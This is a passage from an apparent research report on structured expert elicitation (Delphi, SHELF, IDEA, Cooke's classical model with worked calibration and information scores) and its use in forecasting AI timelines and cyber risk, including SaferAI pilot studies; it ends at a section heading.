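An ESPAI respondent reads a definition, types three numbers and moves on. An expert in a structured interview does much more for each answer. Cruickshank, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing in-person and online modes of expert elicitation*, treated students as experts on campus life and asked them, for example, how long someone would wait for a library computer on a particular Monday. Their interviews followed a long-established procedure called the Stanford interview process. With practice questions added, as in some forecasting training, the steps are:

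1. The interviewer and the expert agree on what the question means. The wait starts when the first person arrives after 12:45pm and ends when that person gets a computer. The expert can answer in seconds, minutes or hours.
2. They go through a short summary of past data and other evidence.
3. The expert answers practice questions and finds out how often she was right.
4. She gives a low and a high value, and the interviewer asks what could make the true value fall outside them.
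5. She gives her best guess.
6. The interviewer restates her answers in different words, so that she hears what they imply.
7. She confirms the answers or changes them.

Some of the students did change their answers after the follow-up questions, but this kind of questioning takes time. *Facing the Experts* (Baker, Bosetti and colleagues, 2014) reports that in traditional interviews, an interviewer spends from a few hours to several days with each expert. The median ESPAI respondent, by contrast, finished the whole survey in about 16 minutes.

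### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The Delphi, SHELF and IDEA protocols combine such steps with a way of pooling several experts' answers. In a Delphi study, experts fill in the same questionnaire in several rounds, without ever talking to each other directly. After each round, a facilitator shows everyone the group's answers without names, and the experts can revise their own.

Delphi originally aimed for consensus, though many current users don't insist on it. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues cite reviews in which answers converged without necessarily becoming more accurate. Improvement in accuracy seems to depend on whether experts see each other's reasons as well as their numbers. Even then, experts who can't talk to each other have trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

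In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts working with a facilitator first write down private judgments, then discuss them and agree on one probability distribution. The facilitator asks for the distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to pretend to have changed their mind.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and give private estimates, then see the group's estimates and discuss the differences. Each expert then gives a second estimate anonymously, and the analysts combine these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, and the analysts can report how far they differ. Cooke's method limits discussion and gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions.

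### Getting people to give wider ranges

People's ranges are usually too narrow, so their 90% ranges often contain the true value much less than 90% of the time.

In 2004, Soll and Klayman tried asking for each end of a range separately. They asked people for a number that the true value was 90% likely to be above, and in a separate question for a number it was 90% likely to be below. The two numbers form an 80% range. Asking separately is meant to make people search their memory twice and think of different evidence for each bound.

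In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) made people consider every possible value. To forecast the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead, 103 participants divided 100% probability among nine bands, from below 40°F to 110°F or above. A program then found each person's 90% range by starting with the most likely band and adding its neighbours. In two more experiments, 116 people forecast the temperature in Washington and 334 estimated when US presidents were first elected. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true value.

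| Method and subject | Target | Ordinary range question | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds (Soll and Klayman) | 80% | 39% | 57% |
| Separate bounds, Pittsburgh temperature | 90% | 74% | 74% |
| Bands, Pittsburgh temperature | 90% | 74% | 88% |
| Bands, Washington temperature | 90% | 29% | 74% |
| Bands, presidents | 90% | 54% | 77% |

Asking for each bound separately cut the shortfall from 41 points to 23, judging by the figures for Soll and Klayman in an essay co-written by Mandelkern. Hu and Simmons (2023) call the benefit slight, and Haran and colleagues found none in an experiment in Pittsburgh. However, every participant in that experiment answered in all the formats, so one format may have influenced the answers in another.

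Using bands doubled the average width of people's ranges on the questions about presidents, from 18 years to 36. People expressed their uncertainty better, but the midpoints of their ranges were no more accurate. Participants who had used bands also gave wider ranges on ordinary range questions afterwards (21 years, against 16 for those who had not yet used them), which suggests that the exercise changed how they thought.

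The width of the bands also affects the answers. In the Washington experiment, people given narrower bands used more of them, but not enough to make up the difference, so their ranges were narrower. Hu and Simmons found that spelling out a full distribution usually made people more overconfident. They measured confidence in a single prediction instead of the width of a range, so the two results can both be right, but they show that bands don't always reduce overconfidence.

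Another approach lets people choose their own level of confidence. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a question with four steps: the lowest realistic value, the highest, the best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. Analysts can then stretch or shrink everyone's range to the same level of confidence. If L, U and B are the lowest, highest and best values, C is the stated confidence and S is the level the analysts want, the new bounds are

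lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess for a milestone is 20 years, and she is 60% confident that it will take between 10 and 50. Linear extrapolation converts this to an 80% range by multiplying the distance from her best guess to each bound by 80/60, which gives bounds of about 7 and 60 years. This method assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the range's width, which can give absurd results for dates. If she were 50% confident in a range of 5 to 50 years, her 80% range would start four years before the survey.

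Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried the four-step question in three small studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts on infectious diseases or marine life. On average, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. That was better than in previous studies, but those involved different people and questions. In a direct comparison, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to a three-step version that fixed the level of confidence in advance. The 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or close to nothing.

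### Does it help to ask for bounds first?

IDEA and SHELF both ask for the bounds before the best guess, partly to keep people from anchoring on the best guess and partly to make them consider extreme cases. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested this order in three experiments with 550 members of the public, who were randomly assigned to give their best guess either before or after the bounds and the confidence rating. All the answers were percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head.

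Best guesses were wrong by about 22 percentage points on average when they were asked for first and by about 20 when they were asked for last. Only one of nine comparisons was statistically significant, and the researchers advise scepticism. But all nine went in the same direction, and the pooled effect of 0.29 standard deviations was clearly above zero (95% interval 0.12 to 0.45). Asking for bounds first probably improves best guesses a little, though it adds three questions. It did not make the ranges wider or better calibrated. After the researchers adjusted everyone's ranges to 80% confidence, only 62% to 67% contained the true value.

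Other methods may achieve more for a similar effort. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer program that gives people a series of choices and calculates which values are consistent with their answers. Across four experiments, the program produced less overconfident ranges and more accurate best guesses than eight methods in which people gave estimates directly. Analysts can also improve calibration after the survey by combining several people's ranges, as Park and Budescu showed with data that included Soll and Klayman's.

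### An hour of training

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, because it randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams of about 15. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. The hour-long training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average different opinions, and to guard against both overconfidence and excessive caution. Trainees also took a test in which they stated how sure they were of each answer, then saw how they had done.

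The researchers measured overconfidence as the probability people gave to the outcome they thought most likely, minus how often they were right.

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

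Training cut overconfidence by more than half, mostly by making people less confident, and the effect lasted through the forecasting year. People in their third year of forecasting were no better calibrated than newcomers. Forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated either.

However, these forecasters had little overconfidence for training to reduce. The entry form already made everyone divide 100% among all the possible outcomes, and they regularly saw their scores. In older experiments that Moore and colleagues review, one of which included 22 hour-long sessions, the benefits of training faded and carried over poorly to other tasks. Training takes only an hour, but it is unlikely to produce the tournament's results in experts who never find out whether they were right.

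### Incoherent answers and round numbers

Bands also prevent the falling curves that led the ESPAI team to discard hundreds of answers. Someone who gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2035, 25% from 2035 to 2045 and 30% from 2045 to 2065 implies a cumulative curve of 10%, 35% and 65%, which cannot fall because each band adds to the total. The format would also suit the ESPAI respondents who seem to have divided 100% among the three dates, since dividing probability among periods is roughly what they were trying to do.

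Clearer instructions also seem to help. In Mandel and colleagues' first two experiments, only about 75% of the sets of answers were complete and in a logically possible order. The share rose to 89% in the third, after the researchers added a reminder that the lowest value should be below the best guess and the highest above it. They also moved the task to the start of the survey and tightened the check for inattentive participants, so the reminder may not explain the whole increase.

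Analysts can also repair incoherent answers. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked for four logically related probabilities and then adjusted them to obey the rules of probability. Accuracy improved by 0.96 standard deviations, over three times the effect of asking for bounds first.

None of these trials measured whether people round less. In IDEA, experts who forecast a single event give a lowest and a highest probability before their best one, so someone who answers 10% can show whether she means 8% to 12% or 1% to 30%. But a bound on the probability of a one-off event is hard to define exactly, and Hanea and colleagues treat the bounds mainly as a way to make people think harder. In their data, people who gave narrower bounds were not significantly more accurate or better calibrated, so narrow bounds are no reason to trust a forecast more.

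### What discussion does to accuracy

Discussion is the step aimed most directly at clearing up ambiguous definitions. Experts may discover that they have been answering different questions, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters did. It is harder to establish whether discussion also improves forecasts.

Hanea and colleagues analysed IDEA forecasts from the same geopolitical tournament, in which 150 people worked in groups of about ten. Together they answered 155 questions, though nobody answered more than 96. Most participants had better Brier scores after the discussion than before it. Those who posted more comments and read more of the material others shared also scored better, but they may already have been keener or better informed. No control group made a second estimate without a discussion, so some of the improvement after discussion could come from thinking about the question twice.

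Individual scores can also improve without the group learning anything. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, then each moves halfway towards the average. Their average Brier score falls from 0.387 to 0.367 if the event happens, and from 0.187 to 0.167 if it doesn't. But the group's average forecast is still 40%, so the improvement doesn't help a survey team that publishes only the average.

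In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues randomly divided 76 people into eight groups to forecast 14 quantities for the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. Individual and group judgments both improved in the second round, after a discussion that the authors say cleared up ambiguous wording. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' forecasts.

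The firmest evidence that working in teams helps comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned forecasters to work in teams or alone. Team members were right more often, but only by about two percentage points. They had also received advice on how to work together and could share their forecasts, so discussion may not account for all of the difference.

In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used IDEA to ask five groups of five people whether 25 published findings in social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Participants classified 84% correctly, spending about half an hour on each finding. In four earlier projects, the accuracy of simple surveys ranged from 58% to 86%. The findings differed between projects, so only a simple survey about the same 25 could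 show whether the full IDEA protocol was needed to reach 84%.

### Agreement and conformity

Experts who agree after a discussion may have learned from each other, or they may have given in to a confident colleague. Delphi keeps the experts anonymous to reduce the pressure to give in. IDEA makes only the second estimate anonymous, so experts can defend a view openly and still change their minds in private. But in both protocols they see each other's numbers, which can anchor their own estimates.

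Hanea and colleagues report some evidence that participants did not simply copy one another. If everyone had moved towards the group's average, the errors of people in the same group should have become more alike, but the correlation between members' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion. Participants did become more confident, but the increase was not clearly related to how active they had been. Hanea and colleagues suspect that people narrowed their ranges because they had seen other people's.

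SHELF makes conformity harder to detect because the group has to agree on a final distribution and the experts give no private second estimates to compare it with. An analyst can compare the final distribution with the experts' first judgments, but can't tell from this whether a change came from evidence or from pressure to conform.

### Interviewers, briefings and number lines

An interviewer can notice when an expert has misunderstood a question, but may also influence the answer. Asking an expert what could make a wait longer than expected brings long waits to mind. A briefing with past data gives all the experts the same starting figure, so any error it causes won't average out across their answers. Hemming and colleagues therefore left out background data unless it was public and necessary to make a question clear.

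Cruickshank and colleagues randomly assigned students to an interview or an online form. Thirty-nine students took part in interviews and 34 completed the form, which also asked for the bounds first. On the seven directly comparable questions, the researchers found no significant overall difference in accuracy or in the width of the ranges. The interviews took a median of 90 minutes and the form 36.

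Neither method produced well-calibrated answers. The true value should have fallen outside the students' 90% ranges 10% of the time, but it did so 55% of the time in the interviews and 51% online. The interviewed students were very overconfident even though the interviewer had asked for bounds first, probed for surprising scenarios and restated the answers. One person conducted all the interviews and everyone received the same background information, so the experiment can't show how much the interviewer or the information affected the answers.

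The researchers asked 20 questions but excluded 13 from the comparison. For eight of the excluded questions, the online form displayed a number line that did not include the true value. Students could extend the line, but it anchored them strongly, and their answers were significantly less accurate than those from the interviews. The finding that the two methods performed equally well therefore applies only to online questions without this fault.

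A simple remedy is for the form to ask for each person's own low and high values first and draw the number line from those, as a survey of wind energy experts did. Such a fault is harder to find when a survey is about the distant future. The researchers noticed the one in their survey only because the true values became known soon afterwards, and they warn that analysts might otherwise have accepted the anchored answers as legitimate.

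## Weighting experts by their calibration

The students Cruickshank and colleagues questioned remained badly overconfident even after long, careful interviews. Analysts can measure overconfidence instead of trying to cure it, and give more weight to the experts who have less of it. The best-known method is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

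### Seed questions and two scores

Experts in such a study answer both the questions of interest, whose answers nobody knows, and seed questions from the same field. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, which asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016 (the answer was 200).

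For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four ranges. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, the true answer falls into these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, which for ten seed questions means 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 answers on average.

The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit those rates. In the formulas that Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out, N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the expected share of answers in range i, and sᵢ is the actual share:

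x = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

An empty range adds nothing to the sum. If the shares match exactly, x is zero, and it grows as they diverge. For an expert whose true rates are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, x roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score C is the probability that such an expert would get an x at least this large by bad luck:

C = P(χ² ≥ x) = erfc(√(x/2)) + √(2x/π) × e^(−x/2)

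Here erfc is the complementary error function, which any spreadsheet can calculate. Cooke uses C as a measure of quality, though statisticians would call it a p-value and might reject an expert who scores below 0.05.

An expert could get a decent calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analysts choose a background interval that holds every expert's points and the true answer, with a margin at each end. If rᵢ is the share of that interval covered by the expert's range i, her information on the question is

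I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

and her information score is the average over all the seed questions. (This is the version for quantities on an ordinary scale; analysts use logarithms for those that span several orders of magnitude.) Her weight is C × I if C reaches a cutoff, and zero otherwise.

### A worked example

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, answer ten seed questions. Anna's four ranges contain 0, 5, 5 and 0 of the true answers, so all ten lie between her 5% and 95% points. Ben's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six answers lie outside his 5% and 95% points, when only one should.

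Anna: x = 20 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)] = 20 × 0.105 = 2.11

Ben: x = 20 × [0.6 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.45)] = 20 × (1.075 − 0.324) = 15.01

Putting these into the formula for C gives 0.147 + 0.404, or about 0.55, for Anna. For Ben it gives 0.0001 + 0.0017, or about 0.002.

For the information score, suppose the background interval always runs from 0 to 100. Anna typically gives 20, 50 and 80 as her three points, while Ben gives 35, 50 and 65.

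Anna: I = 0.1 ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.23

Ben: I = 0.1 ln(0.05/0.35) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.15) = 0.79

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Product | 0.125 | 0.0014 |
| Share of the weight without a cutoff | 99% | 1% |

Ben's information score is more than three times Anna's, but her calibration score is about 300 times his. Calibration dominates because x appears in an exponent. If half the answers outside the 90% ranges are too low and half are too high, each additional miss multiplies the calibration score by a smaller factor than the one before.

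| Misses out of ten | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.000005 |

Anna would have scored higher with two misses than with none, because 90% ranges that never miss are probably too wide. Bias also lowers the score. An expert whose 90% ranges contain all ten answers, but whose 50% points are always too low, scores about 0.001, even lower than Ben's score.

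Gaps this large are normal in practice. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that across 33 studies the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. In a later set of 49 studies, Cooke and his co-authors found that about three quarters of the 530 experts would fail the conventional calibration test at the 5% level.

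### Pooling the answers

The analysts average the experts' probability distributions using these weights. The ESPAI team similarly averages its respondents' curves, but weights them equally. A computer program chooses the cutoff by trying different values and scoring each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. It keeps the cutoff whose combination has the highest product of calibration and information scores.

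The cutoff often removes experts with good scores. Cooke says a smaller group already captures what they contributed, so removing them is not a rejection. The cutoff also serves a theoretical purpose by making the weight a proper scoring rule in the long run. Over enough questions, experts can then maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe.

In one variant, the analysts calculate the information score separately for each question. An expert can then reduce her influence on questions she knows little about by giving a wide range.

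### Do the weights help on new questions?

The program picks weights that do well on the seed questions, so testing the combination on those same questions overstates its performance. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. He also asked whether it rewards honesty on each separate question, which a long-run guarantee doesn't establish.

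Researchers can rarely check experts' answers to the target questions, because studies use expert judgment when the true answers are unavailable. They therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same method in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009). According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng found no significant difference between the two weightings across 40 studies, although an earlier analysis of 28 had favoured performance weights.

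Cooke objects that leaving out single questions is biased against his method, and he has a neat example. One expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well and should get equal weight. But if the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads has four times the other's weight, and the combination gives the missing tail a probability of only

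0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

instead of 0.5. The same happens with every toss, always in the wrong direction. Over ten tosses, the combination looks about 90 times worse than it is (0.5/0.32 to the tenth power). The bias is real, but the example makes it as large as possible by having the experts tie. If one expert were far ahead, removing one toss would hardly change the weights.

Holding back several questions at once reduces the problem. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) split the seed questions of 13 studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. *The effect of the number of seed variables* (Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014) tried every possible split. Colson and Cooke then used the 2014 paper's code on newer studies but set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, which keeps the weights close to those a study would actually use. The later analysis of 49 studies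 did the same.

| Data and test | Performance weights better | Typical ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 13 studies, each half predicting the other | 20 of 26 runs | not reported |
| 62 older data sets, every split | 45 of 62 | 2.25 to 2.46 |
| 33 newer studies, 80% of seeds set the weights | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| 49 newer studies, 80% of seeds set the weights | 42 of 49 | 1.63 |

Each data set is scored by multiplying calibration by information, and the ratio compares the score under performance weights with the score under equal weights. Cooke's publications give two values for the 62 data sets. The rows overlap, since the 49 studies include most or all of the 33. After removing duplicates and data sets that came from splitting larger studies, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 54 of 73 studies, a result very unlikely to be due to chance.

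Clemen was nevertheless right to suspect that testing performance weights on the seed questions used to set them exaggerates their advantage. On those questions, performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 newer studies, with a typical ratio of 3.4. On held-back questions the ratio fell to 1.4, so more than half of the apparent advantage disappeared. Cooke is also an author of most of the favourable tests, while Clemen, Lin and Cheng got weaker results using a method biased against performance weights. The evidence suggests that performance weights usually help by a moderate amount.

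### Narrower ranges, slightly worse calibration

Performance weights help by narrowing the ranges. Across the 49 studies, the combination's average calibration score on held-back questions was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54), but information rose by more than enough to compensate. In the 33 studies Colson and Cooke analysed, information was about twice as high with performance weights, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range.

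Like ESPAI's mean curve, equal weighting gives a wider range when experts disagree, which protects against individual overconfidence. A volcanologist deciding whether to evacuate a town may need the narrower range that calibration weighting gives, but someone who mainly worries that AI forecasts sound too precise has less reason to prefer it.

Performance weighting also does better on a test that does not use Cooke's scores. Colson and Cooke report that, in Eggstaff's data, the true answer was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions on held-back questions. These predictions come from splitting 62 data sets in every possible way, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million separate forecasts would be.

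Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi also measured the size of the errors. The simplest method, averaging the experts' 50% points, typically had an error 1.65 times as large as that of the performance-weighted combination's median and 1.46 times as large as that of the equally weighted combination's median. So when analysts combined whole distributions, performance weights reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. For the question about ground beef, the experts' 50% points averaged 533, while both combinations had medians close to the true value of 200. These comparisons appear to use the same seed questions that set the weights, so even the 12% may overstate the improvement.

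### Are some experts really better?

Weighting experts by performance makes sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. To test this, Cooke and his co-authors randomly reassigned each panel's answers to imaginary experts, shuffling each seed question separately, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. If good scores were mostly luck, the real panels' scores should have looked like those of the shuffled panels.

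If luck explained everything, the real experts' average calibration score should have been above 95% of the shuffled averages in only two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. The researchers estimate that luck alone might still explain the results in about a fifth of the studies.

This is good evidence that the same people did well on question after question. Cooke and his co-authors also argue that it refutes equal weighting. But even if experts really differ in skill, ten questions may not measure the differences well enough to improve on a simple average. Shuffling also can't show that the differences would last beyond the session. An expert who was tired that day, or who misunderstood what a 5% point is, would do badly on every seed question and might do much better a month later. A retest with new seed questions would show how much of the difference remains.

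### When weighting goes wrong

With few seed questions, a worse-calibrated expert can easily score higher by luck. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, compared a perfectly calibrated expert with an overconfident one whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% of the time with ten. If a panel has several such experts, the chance that at least one outscores the calibrated expert is higher. As a rule of thumb, Cooke says that 20 questions are enough to tell these two experts apart, but that even 50 are too few to distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90% ranges contain the true value 80% of the time.

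The calibration score is also calculated as if the seed questions were independent, but questions about AI rarely are. If one trend drives the answers to all ten, it should be stronger than a perfectly calibrated expert's 95% point one time in 20. All ten answers then fall into her top range, and her calibration score is less than one in a trillion. An expert who was merely lucky about the trend could receive all the weight.

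Seed questions may also test the wrong knowledge. A glaciologist could know how much ice Greenland lost last year and still be a poor judge of sea level in 2100. Splitting the seed questions can't reveal this problem, because the held-back questions are the same kind. According to Cooke, researchers have later observed the answers to the target questions in only a few studies.

Performance weighting also depends on having at least one well-calibrated expert. Among the 33 newer studies, the typical gain was 1.54 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and only 1.14 where it was below. In a study of surgical procedures, the best expert scored 0.03. Performance weights looked clearly better than equal weights on all ten seed questions together, but when Colson and Cooke held some back to test the weights, the performance-weighted combination scored less than half as well as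 the equally weighted one.

Finally, the method can give one expert all the weight. In 12 of the 33 studies, the combination that used separate weights for each question was identical to the best expert's own answers. This doesn't necessarily hurt the scores. In the 49 studies, the typical gain was 2.0 where one expert got all the weight and 1.4 elsewhere, presumably because this happens when one expert is much better than the rest.

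But it can make the result fragile. A 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them had no weight in some cases and all of it in others, depending on which three questions were left out. Willy Aspinall, who has run many such studies, prefers a cutoff low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but says it has worked well in practice.

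### Track records and psychological tests

Seed questions substitute for a record of an expert's real forecasts. Researchers who have such a record can use it directly. The Good Judgment Project used forecasting records to pick its superforecasters, which Colson and Cooke describe as giving zero weight to 98% of the participants.

Hanea and colleagues tried both approaches on a smaller scale. Each year from the third year of their tournament, they put the previous year's best forecasters into one group, without telling them. This group was more accurate than the others every year, though the difference was not statistically significant. For 2013–14, they also calculated Cooke's weights within the group. These weights performed slightly better than equal weights, but the difference was again not significant, and they were tested on the same questions used to set them. Weighting probably couldn't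 help much in a group of about ten people who were all good forecasters already.

Comparing track records fairly is harder than averaging Brier scores, because people choose which questions to answer and when. A forecast made the day before the outcome is much easier than one made three months ahead. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, adapted a model from educational testing to deal with this. In its basic form, the probability that a person with skill θ answers a question correctly is

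P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates skilled from unskilled people. If a is 1, someone with a skill of 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. A right answer to the hard question therefore counts for more. The researchers extended this to probability forecasts and allowed for their timing. Their results suggest that such methods assess skill better than the simpler ones in many earlier studies.

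The paper also compared track records with psychological tests as predictors of accuracy, using two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Intelligence measured before the tournament consistently predicted accuracy. Such tests were useful while forecasters had few scored forecasts, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results accumulated. Earlier work reviewed in the paper had linked accuracy to skill with numbers, reflective thinking, open-mindedness and knowledge of the subject.

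Tests have the advantage that researchers can give them on the first day, before any forecast has come due. But they would probably distinguish less well among AI researchers than among tournament volunteers, because nearly all AI researchers are good with numbers.

### Correcting the answers instead

The classical model weights experts' answers without changing them. Colson and Cooke warn that the word "calibration" misleads engineers, who calibrate an instrument by adjusting its scale. Recalibration is a different method that uses an expert's past errors to correct new answers.

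An example that Cooke uses for another purpose shows how much the difference can matter. Two forecasters each predict rain on 1,000 days, giving 100 forecasts each at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For one forecaster, it rains at exactly the stated rates. For the other, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17.

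Cooke concludes that Brier scores are a poor basis for weights, because they can reward a badly calibrated expert. One could equally conclude that the second forecaster's forecasts are too informative to discard. It always rains when she gives a probability above 50% and never rains otherwise, so anyone who knows her record could recalibrate her forecasts and never be wrong. Weighting by calibration would instead give her almost no influence.

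An analyst could also correct Ben's answers. Only four of the ten true answers fell between his 5% and 95% points, so the analyst could treat those points as the limits of a 40% range. If his uncertainty follows a bell curve, a real 90% range has to be about 3.1 times as wide, and his "35 to 65" becomes roughly 3 to 97. His forecast still counts, though his corrected range is wider than Anna's.

Small samples also make recalibration unreliable. Ben's ranges caught four answers out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. An analyst would need to widen his ranges by a factor of 11 if the true rate were 12%, but only 1.5 if it were 74%. A single correction estimated for the whole panel would be less noisy, but it would also widen the ranges of experts who were already well calibrated. Experts who know that an analyst will widen their ranges may also give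 narrower ones to compensate.

Like simple averaging, weighting can't remove an error that all the experts share. Recalibration can correct a shared error by shifting the whole group's answers, if the error in the new forecasts has the same direction and a similar size as the error in the earlier ones. The XPT results show that this assumption is risky. Participants underestimated progress on the AI questions, and a correction learned from those questions would have made their hydrogen forecasts worse.

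## Would these methods improve surveys of AI timelines and risk?

Several teams have tried structured elicitation on AI, mostly for risks over the next few years. Their studies show which problems the methods fix in practice, but not yet whether the forecasts improve, because the events are hypothetical or still in the future.

### Cyberattacks, one step at a time

SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, piloted the IDEA protocol with cybersecurity experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe the pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. They made an estimate for each of five tasks from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, assuming that the task was the hardest the model could solve.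 They knew that professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

Seven of the 20 people invited completed the two-hour online workshop, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misread the question. The participants worked in two groups. For each task, they read a description, wrote down an estimate, discussed it for five minutes and estimated again. The table gives the published answers for the three easiest tasks, along with the fastest human team's time. Two people gave no answers after the second task.

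| Hardest task solved | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30, 28, 35, 27% | 28, 29, 28, 28% | 25, 75, 25.5% | 25.5, 30, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 55, 40, 35, 42% | 45, 41, 35, 45% | 27, 25.1, 30% | 27, 28, 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40, 30, 50% | 40, 32, 45% | 30, 30% | 30, 30% |

One person in Group B changed their answer from 75% to 30% on the easiest task, probably because the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding. A plain questionnaire, with no discussion, would have recorded 75%.

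The groups also settled on different views. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. Group B thought that isolated puzzles are weak evidence about the messy work of making real malware. Murray and colleagues attribute the gap to the discussions, but on the 42-minute task the groups' averages were 43% and 27% before they discussed it and 42% and 28% afterwards. They had already discussed the first task by then, and two groups are too few to tell whether that discussion caused the gap or the groups' members already differed.

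For SaferAI's next study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. For ransomware attacks on a smaller company, the experts estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage. A full set was 50 estimates, each in the four-step format. Superforecasters led a discussion between the two rounds, and the process took weeks or months.

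Even so, some experts made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. These disagreements compound because the model multiplies the estimates together. An expert whose answers for attackers, attempts, success and damage are each 80% higher than a colleague's gets a total risk about ten times as high (1.8⁴ ≈ 10.5).

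The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. It measures consistency with the group rather than calibration, since the whole group could be wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

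To save experts' time, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower, and its total increase in risk could be less than a tenth of the human estimate. It sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would have a smaller effect. Other teams have tried similar panels, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) mentions one whose ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's. Comparing a simulated panel with nine people of unknown accuracy can't show that its forecasts are good, and the panel can't measure what real experts believe.

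### A Delphi study of 24 risks

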